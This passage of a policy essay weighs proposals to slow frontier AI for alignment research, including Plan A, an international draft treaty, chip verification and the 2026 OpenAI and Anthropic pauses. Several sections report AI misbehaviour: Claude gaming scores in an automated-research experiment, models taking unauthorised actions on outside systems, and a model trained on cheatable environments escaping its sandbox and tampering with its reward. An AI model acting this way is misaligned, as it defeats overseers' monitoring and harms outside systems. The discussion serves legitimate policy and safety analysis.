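Lawmakers can protect Barbara's experiment by exempting safety research, as Amodei's waiting period would. Officials would still have to decide what counts as safety research, which the AI Futures Project found hard when designing its own rules. The military gap is harder to close because the governments that write the rules want the weapons. If a single misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, civilian rules don't reduce the chance of one from a military programme. The gap matters less while commercial companies build the most capable models. It would matter much more if governments began training their own, or if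 companies could avoid a rule by working under a defence contract.

In another of the essay's stories, Congress requires a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Open-weight models above the limit disappear, and so does the outside research into how they work. A safety rule could plausibly slow alignment research this way. A government could instead require companies to give researchers access, but that access would probably be narrower than having the model itself.

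### Benefits that arrive later

Koonin gives many examples of AI's current uses, such as helping chemists find possible drugs, improving the reading of medical scans, and speeding up work on materials and weather forecasts. Delaying such uses costs money and sometimes leads to deaths. He says doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers would lose out if AI were restrained, and he doubts that any government could resist these groups indefinitely.

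How much this should count depends on how much the delay helps alignment. Suppose that slowing AI for a year would delay medicines enough to cause a million deaths (an invented figure). With eight billion people alive, a 1-in-8,000 chance of killing everyone would cause the same number of deaths on average. The delay would therefore save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that.

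If we weigh a small chance of extinction against nearly certain deaths, which not everyone accepts doing, the harm from delay isn't enough reason by itself to reject regulation unless the possible gain in safety is tiny. The argument from delay is strongest when combined with the claim that rules have no effect, which needs its own evidence.

The harm from delay also depends on which systems a rule delays. The benefits Koonin describes are coming from models that already exist. A limit on training more capable models would leave those in use and delay only further improvements, while a ban on releasing a finished model would keep it from doctors and engineers. Lost benefits are therefore a much better argument against rules on release than against limits on training, and rules on release may gain little time for alignment research.

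Koonin does propose some oversight. He wants frontier developers in the US to keep detailed records of their safety tests and incidents and give a government body confidential access to them. He also wants public money for interpretability, the study of what a model has learned and how it works inside, because companies have too little reason to fund research whose results everyone can use.

### The case for preparing to pace AI without doing it yet

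More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter by the time the Institute for Progress analysed it in 2026. Fist and Khan, who work at the institute, made the same case as its analysis in an essay on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith's blog. They identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response.

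Evidence supports the first claim. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. It is less clear whether automation is already speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's tests suggest a faster trend since its Mythos models, but as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI had measured no recent speedup.

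They consider the dangers plausible but hard to assess, and slowing AI a drastic step given how much good AI could do. They also think "pacing" is too vague to judge. Their version would apply only if automated research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. The government would then encourage companies to move staff and compute to safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or spreading existing AI. Under this version, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

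For now, the Institute for Progress would accept only policies that target serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. The policies must also not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. In theory, these conditions address most complaints about government failure.

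The institute lists 23 measures that it thinks pass. It says Congress should require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and publish the principles they train their models to follow. It also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, at least $84 million a year. The list also includes developing ways to verify international agreements and tightening controls on chip exports. The institute would leave disclosure of more general technical data voluntary.

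The institute also thinks that doing nothing could lead to worse regulation. If automated research caused serious harm, the public would demand action, and politicians might pass something like the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. That would slow AI research but also deprive everyone else of computing power. The institute supports this prediction mainly with that one example. Still, people who distrust government will find it hard to dismiss, because they have most reason to fear a government that is unprepared and panicking.

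Fist and Khan want to be able to move effort away from the most powerful models, but they also want to extend America's lead in AI, and a reader of their essay noticed a tension between these goals. Stricter export controls could extend the lead by slowing rivals, without speeding up American research. Building more power stations and data centres could speed it up, because companies could use them for the automated research that worries Fist and Khan.

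The plan also depends on thresholds that do not yet exist. The institute would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop them with companies and outside experts, but they would be guidelines, and nobody has promised to follow them. Crossing a threshold would only prompt the government to consider shifting resources. If officials and companies then could not agree, the government would know more about the danger but would still need a law to make anyone slow down.

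## The view that only limits shared by rival countries would help

People who hold this view mostly agree that alignment researchers need more time, but they doubt that any one country can provide it. If the US slows its developers and China does nothing, they argue, a Chinese company will eventually train the dangerous model instead, and the US will have given up its lead for a short delay.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that a pause by the US alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the US and China paused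 together but nobody else did, they think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How big the American lead is

The six-month figure dates from 2025, and the AI Futures Project's newer estimate is about a year. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, described China as behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But he was defending American chip restrictions at the time, and a country that is years behind in chips can be only months behind in models.

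Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the lead smaller than it looks, because a country can run one without being able to train it. In 2025 Scher and colleagues gave two examples of near-frontier models, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight. A government can stop its companies from publishing more of these models, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

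A lead of six to twelve months is long enough for some domestic rules. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days fits easily within it. Waits for four models in a row would add up to 8 to 12 months, roughly the whole lead. That is an upper limit on the delay, since a company could continue other research during each wait.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks this arithmetic overstates China's independence. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the US slows China too. Chinese developers can read American research, train their models on American models' answers, and perhaps steal the models themselves. Suppose they are six months behind and half their progress (an invented figure) comes from American work. If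 American developers stop, Chinese developers continue at half speed and need twelve months to catch up.

Kokotajlo therefore wants the US to regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, a domestic rule would shrink the US lead less than critics fear. But the effect ends when the follower catches up and has nothing left to copy. After that, an American slowdown holds back only Americans. Copying might turn six months into a year, but not into the decade that Kokotajlo wants for alignment research.

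### How Plan A would work

His group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a way to gain that decade in *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms-control deal. The US and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to worry that the other is cutting corners.

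Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments start with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China, can make them. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and each government sends auditors to check.

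Next they look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators trace the others through sales records. By the paper's estimate, these methods could find 98.5% of existing chips.

The governments then move the chips they have found to licensed data centres, which inspectors from the other country may enter. Devices installed there show both sides what the chips are doing. Alexander says the devices would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the first set would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

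Once each side can see what the other is doing, existing companies would keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies would also have to publish what happens in their research data centres, including their training methods and alignment techniques, while customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this to speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. He doesn't want a world regulator, so each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify the results.

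In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising at about the level of top human experts. Very large numbers of these AI systems then work on alignment. The plan doesn't depend on the systems being trustworthy, because they are kept inside data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops before anyone builds one. In the scenario, researchers become very confident in their alignment methods around 2040, but the halt can continue if they need longer.

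Plan A needs China's consent. Alexander argues that China might agree because its leaders also worry about disruption and cannot rule out a catastrophe, and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. The same tie gives American leaders a reason to refuse, but the scenario assumes that the US makes only good decisions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would come to share the project's view of AI by 2028. He added that a government that did believe in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies.

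The authors themselves put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### A draft agreement that stops much sooner

Scher and colleagues propose keeping AI models below the level of top human experts. Their draft agreement, led by the US and China but open to every country, would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller runs freely. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

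The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for training, 16 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴. That many unmonitored chips would therefore be too slow to pose much of a threat, at least with present methods.

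The table compares the two proposals.

| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Models above a ceiling that both countries raise together | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| What it allows | Training and selling models below the ceiling | Existing models, small training runs, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars |
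| How countries check | Chip tracking, inspected data centres, published research | Chip tracking, inspected data centres, intelligence work, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers |
| Where capability stops | About the level of top human experts, in the mid-2030s | Roughly where it is when the agreement takes effect |
| When it ends | When researchers are very confident of alignment, around 2040 in the scenario | When alignment methods have worked for years and experts agree on them, possibly after decades |

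The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI systems can do the alignment research. Plan A needs AI systems that can do research as well as top humans, because Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably fail even with ten years. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and may be neither aligned nor controllable. More capable systems might solve it, but the agreement is meant to prevent the risk of building them.

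They also disagree about whether other countries need to join. Alexander regards bringing them in as a nice gesture, since none of them alone can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues think a third country would catch up in a few years, so they want sanctions for countries that refuse to join and stronger measures if sanctions fail. They describe the stronger measures only vaguely, as means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project.

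They admit that no government is ready to sign. They suggest building up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency between governments.

### Chips that inspectors never find

Inspectors have to check that a country's declared chips are doing what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. Plan A allows for inspectors missing some. Alexander supposes that China hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The Plan A group calculates that this project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better AI systems) and gain a decisive advantage.

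This is a model's output, not a measurement. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. They think more work could greatly improve the analysis.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. If a country with a million advanced chips hid 1.5% of them, it would have 15,000 hidden chips. At the speed assumed above, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. The draft agreement bans runs of that size outright.

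Plan A can tolerate more cheating than that because the AI models it permits keep improving, so a secret project would be competing with better AI that everyone else already had. Under the draft agreement, everyone else has stopped, so a secret project of the same size could get far ahead, which is why a stricter halt needs better inspection.

A recent American case suggests that sales records may not lead investigators to every chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating suspected smuggling, and the department put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Nvidia's records would show a sale to Megaspeed but not necessarily where the chips went afterwards.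 Plan A's inspectors would have China's help, which those agents lacked, but they would still have to worry about chips that Chinese officials wanted to keep.

Military systems are another difficulty. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons. Developers train large models in data centres, so these obstacles matter less for limits on training than for promises about how armies use AI.

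### Better algorithms

Limits on chips depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

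So their agreement restricts research as well as chips. They dislike this and say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think restricting research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would be a sign of illegal research.

Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, so that most AI progress comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count. But it requires companies to publish their research. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader objected that somebody would then probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on ordinary hardware. He wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for sharing results, and noted that the US has restricted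 knowledge about radar and nuclear weapons for decades.

Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small laboratory would be unlikely to make such a discovery. Someone from the project argued that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. A further reply, about trust, was that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly and neither could catch the other.

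That reply shows that secrecy would not save the deal, but publication wouldn't either, since it would give everyone the same algorithm. Both plans depend on nobody finding the algorithm for a long time. They try to delay its discovery in different ways, and the draft agreement's direct ban looks more effective if governments can enforce it. Someone who had worked on the scenario for months suggested a third option, which is to let algorithms improve but restrict the supply of chips much more heavily. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

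### What happens if the treaty fails

Arms-control treaties often end before the danger they address does. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The START treaties lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The US left the Iran deal in 2018. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has lasted longer, but its members were not giving up a military advantage.

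Limits on AI may also lose their effect faster than limits on weapons. A treaty that allows a country 1,550 nuclear warheads restricts it about as much after ten years as it did at the start. A limit of 10²⁴ operations on training allows a more dangerous model every year unless research stops or governments keep lowering the limit.

Alexander regards the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, so Plan A's first response is to try to solve alignment within a decade or two.

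The second answer deals with the aftermath of a collapse. If countries keep building data centres during a slowdown, they will have far more computing power when it ends, perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much by Kokotajlo's estimate, and the race would resume much faster than before. Researchers call this build-up an overhang. To prevent it, he wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's data centres, or each could build its own near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

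It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this. In the scenario, AI does most of the work by the late 2030s and its output pays people's incomes, so losing the data centres would be an economic disaster. The prospect of that loss would discourage both countries from leaving the deal, but it would also make each fear a false accusation, and the threat might be too severe to carry out over a small violation.

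Scher and colleagues face a version of the same problem. Their proposed agreement leaves existing chips in place so people can keep using today's AI, but a country that withdrew could then start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might force it to spend ten years or more rebuilding first. They chose to keep the chips, despite the shorter warning time, because they think governments are more likely to accept that.

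### The fear of permanent surveillance

Some critics would rather accept the risks of AI than live under a system that monitors every computer forever. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips. One such chip, the H100, costs about $40,000, so nobody has one in a phone or laptop. Hundreds of ordinary chips wired together are a poor substitute, because slow connections and limited memory make each one much less useful than its raw speed suggests.

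The draft agreement is more intrusive. It tracks researchers as well as chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse these powers. They note that the US already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research, and argue that narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries would reduce the danger. They also think the alternative is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

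This comparison helps only if the company would succeed in controlling it, and the same paper argues that it probably wouldn't. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away would see neither danger as close, and would see the new police powers as the only certain result.

Alexander's reassurance about laptops is convincing for the first years of an agreement, but it weakens with time because better algorithms reduce the hardware that dangerous AI needs. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued. They aren't sure anyone could monitor those computers, and they say it would be wrong to try. Alexander also thinks that stopping technical progress entirely might require measures that look authoritarian, which is one reason he wants to finish within a few decades. A short agreement can probably leave private computers alone, but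 the limits in an indefinite one will stop working unless governments effectively ban research or monitor ordinary computers.

### US and Chinese talks up to December 2026

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI, but they have not agreed to limit chips, training or capability. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump was still reluctant at the time to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

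On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help alignment a little if developers in both countries adopted better tests, but it wouldn't give researchers more time.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human involved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither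 government has explained how it would check compliance with the Shenzhen promise. That promise also does little about misalignment, since a model with the wrong goals can do serious harm without anyone ordering a military operation.

On 20 November Trump went further, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change from his earlier position that regulation would help China. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

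The US is tightening the restrictions that Plan A would replace with joint control. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that a revised bill in Congress would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These policies may make a domestic slowdown safer by keeping China behind, and they may give China more reason to want a deal. But they also give China a reason to build a chip supply that the US can't trace. Trump similarly said that if the US won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

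Even the incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system that requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. If so, the US could still pass the reporting law that the channel needs, and it would learn about its own companies' failures whether or not China ever used the channel.

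## Does extra time produce alignment progress?

Anyone who wants to slow AI down for the sake of alignment assumes that researchers can use the extra time. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI development, the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argued that researchers mostly could not.

### Whether researchers need the newest models

Belrose thinks alignment research depends on watching a model misbehave, changing something and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which in her view companies could already align fairly well. She expected research to stagnate, and plausible but false theories to become widely accepted because nobody could test them.

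Her evidence comes from the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran small experiments. She says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that it failed. She adds that researchers now widely regard the computer scientist Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", also from those years, as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. Once companies had large language models, they learned to turn them into helpful assistants by training them on people's ratings of the models' answers.

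This history supports a weaker conclusion than hers. Before 2020 researchers had no capable model to study, but in a pause they would still have every model already built. They can also learn a lot from small experiments. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin was far weaker than GPT-3, and it is still the standard example of a system that learns the wrong goal. But that experiment didn't show researchers how to fix the problem in a system that writes software.

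Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took the opposite view the same year. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the models they had, and that even a modestly larger model might be catastrophically dangerous. He wrote that the world would have paused at that point if everyone had shared his views. He disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he is married to Anthropic's president, so a pause would presumably have cost him money.

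Nobody paused, and later models did reveal new failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. GPT-4 could not work alone for long enough to show such failures, so Belrose was right that some lessons have to wait for stronger models. But OpenAI then paused access to the model while it used what it had seen to build new tests.

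### How a race shortens each generation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a reason to slow down that holds even if Belrose is right about frontier models. They acknowledge that stronger models make better subjects for alignment research and can do some of the research themselves. But if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each model and use it as an assistant before a stronger one replaces it. They will therefore have made less safety progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

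Suppose each generation of models reveals ten new problems and researchers solve two a month. They solve eight if a generation lasts four months, but only four if a race cuts that to two months. After five months they would have solved all ten, and more time with the same models would not help. Belrose expects researchers to reach that point quickly, while Karnofsky thinks they are a long way from it.

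Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that some safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. They borrow a simple model from Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a company's capability stays below the highest level it knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when capability is about to exceed that level. These tests are of little use to a company that cannot slow down. Being able to slow down therefore makes existing research more valuable, even if the extra time produces no new discoveries.

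### How capability builds up during a pause

During a pause, factories may keep making better chips and researchers may keep finding more efficient methods, which would add to the overhang from new data centres. When the pause ends, a developer can use all of this at once.

Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Algorithms would improve too. At the rate cited earlier, the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, so algorithms would become nine times as efficient in two years. With better chips as well, a training budget would go about 16 times as far after a pause of only two years. That estimate is probably too high, because researchers often need large experiments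 to improve algorithms and a pause would forbid many of them.

After a pause, developers could use a single training run to make the same sixteenfold advance that would otherwise have taken two years and several models. They would have no intermediate models from which to learn what goes wrong. Extra data centres would make the jump even larger. Belrose believes sudden jumps account for almost all of the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, because the previous generation would be too weak to help people control the new one.

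Karnofsky worried about this too, although he favoured a pause. He feared a partial ban that covered large training runs but left companies free to improve hardware, algorithms and existing models. Progress after such a ban might be much faster than if nobody had paused.

Governments could reduce the jump by ending a pause gradually. Suppose they let developers double their effective computing power (computation adjusted for better methods) every three months. Researchers could examine a new model at each step before the next one, and governments could stop the increases if the researchers found something alarming. The sixteenfold increase would take a year. By then, chips and methods would have advanced another fourfold if they kept improving at the same rate, so the limits would have to stay for a second year before developers caught up with what was technically possible.

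Belrose doubts that governments would follow such a schedule, because political pressure to lift the pause all at once would grow as countries outside it caught up. A critic quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 online post by a supporter of a pause, predicts instead that politics would make a pause virtually impossible to end. The critic also thinks controls on training would fail within three or four years because the rewards for secretly breaking the pause would be so large. These are opinions from an informal conversation, though they made the supporter who wrote the post more wary of a pause. A law could address both fears about how a pause would end by setting the conditions and schedule for ending it before it begins, but a later government could still change them.

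### An early pause, a late pause or a steady slowdown

A government that can gain only one extra year has to decide when to use it. The table continues the example in which each generation brings ten new problems and the sixth generation is dangerous. A generation normally lasts four months, and researchers can work on old problems later.

| Invented schedule | Solved when the fifth generation arrives (40 known) | Solved when the sixth arrives (50 known) |
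|---|---|---|
| Race at double speed | 16 | 20 |
| Normal speed | 32 | 40 |
| Extra year during the first generation | 34 | 42 |
| Extra year during the fifth generation | 32 | 50 |
| Extra year spread over all five generations | 40 | 50 |

The early pause is almost useless here because researchers solve the ten known problems in five months and then wait eleven months for another model. A late pause and a steady slowdown both let them finish before the sixth generation. But if the government is wrong and the fifth generation is already dangerous, the late pause starts after the dangerous model exists, with eight known problems still unsolved, while the steady slowdown leaves none unsolved.

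The example assumes that researchers always work at the same speed. If AI systems do more of the research as they improve, a later month yields more research than a month at the start. This favours a late pause and is part of the AI Futures Project's case for a cap on risk. But a government would have to impose a late pause when companies had the most money at stake and when stolen models would do the most harm.

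An early pause could still help with work that doesn't depend on the newest models. Karnofsky thought AI companies might need years to secure their systems against theft. He also guessed, with very low confidence, that an American ban on larger training runs would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a ban would show other countries how serious the danger was and make progress on enforcement more likely.

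A steady slowdown lets much less unused capability build up, since developers keep using new chips and methods, but the rules have to stay in force for years. Karnofsky preferred a similar approach, in which developers would make a small advance, pause until they knew how to continue with negligible risk, and then repeat, possibly for decades.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An experiment in August 2026 gave some evidence on whether AI can do alignment research, which matters for this choice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery, seeking power, revealing private information and obeying disguised harmful requests.

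Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each failure. Each copy read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, the copy trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the copy used the score to plan its next attempt. The copies repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

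The score was the share of the gap between the model's original behaviour and a perfect result that the method closed across three to five public tests. The researchers combined the results so that a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic reports that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on tests Claude had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

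Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The humans covered seven of the ten failures, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Claude took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. Anthropic paid about $4 an hour to run each copy of Claude and $150 an hour to each human. Starting Claude from a human idea made no difference to its results.

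The comparison was unfair to the humans, who had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas Claude tested roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good a method is. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs and six humans closed an average of 20%, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people should choose the tests, let AI search for promising methods and then refine what it finds.

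In a second experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers judged success with the same kind of test that Sonnet had been trying to improve scores on.

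A monitor also found Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts affected the reported results, but the researchers warn that a system that tried harder to hide its cheating might succeed.

The experiment gives both sides some support, but supporters of a late pause get the most. A frontier model did the research, as Belrose would expect, and GPT-4 probably could not have done this work in 2023. But the models it studied were small, and researchers would still have both Claude and those models if training of new systems stopped tomorrow. Her prediction that research would stagnate in a pause is therefore much less convincing now than when she made it.

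The result is weaker evidence that researchers need an extra year, because Claude fixed measurable failures within days. Time was not the main obstacle for those failures, but somebody first had to identify each one and build a test for it. Chen and colleagues note that some dangerous failures may first appear in frontier models. They also expect harder failures to show up only when a model works for days at a time, which would make each experiment much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even with very capable automated researchers, and delay would become more useful.

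### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when both companies paused some of their own work. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions on outside computer systems.

The companies chose to pause without any law requiring it. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither company stopped altogether.

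Anthropic had already paused some work before the summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring it was creating training environments (the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards) faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system for reviewing them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before putting them back.

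Also in the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused testing of its unreleased models' hacking skills, and for several weeks it stopped training those models in its riskier environments. It told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most training had resumed, though some environments stayed closed until people could review them.

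To test the effects of faulty training environments, Anthropic's researchers also trained a powerful model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. Anthropic therefore has good reason to count the April repairs as alignment work, although it says cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

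The April freeze is the best evidence here that a delay can help, because Anthropic already knew what to do and needed time to catch up. But its tests before release had not revealed the behaviour behind the later incidents. Anthropic has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without breaking the rules, and calls the subject "unsettled science".

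OpenAI's first pause also concentrated on protecting its systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI didn't say how many staff moved, but it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its newly secured computers. It estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

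The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, reports that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold and that alignment had improved markedly. In a test that tempted models to attack a computer system instead of solving a hard task, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the system 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the pause probably contributed little to the improvement.

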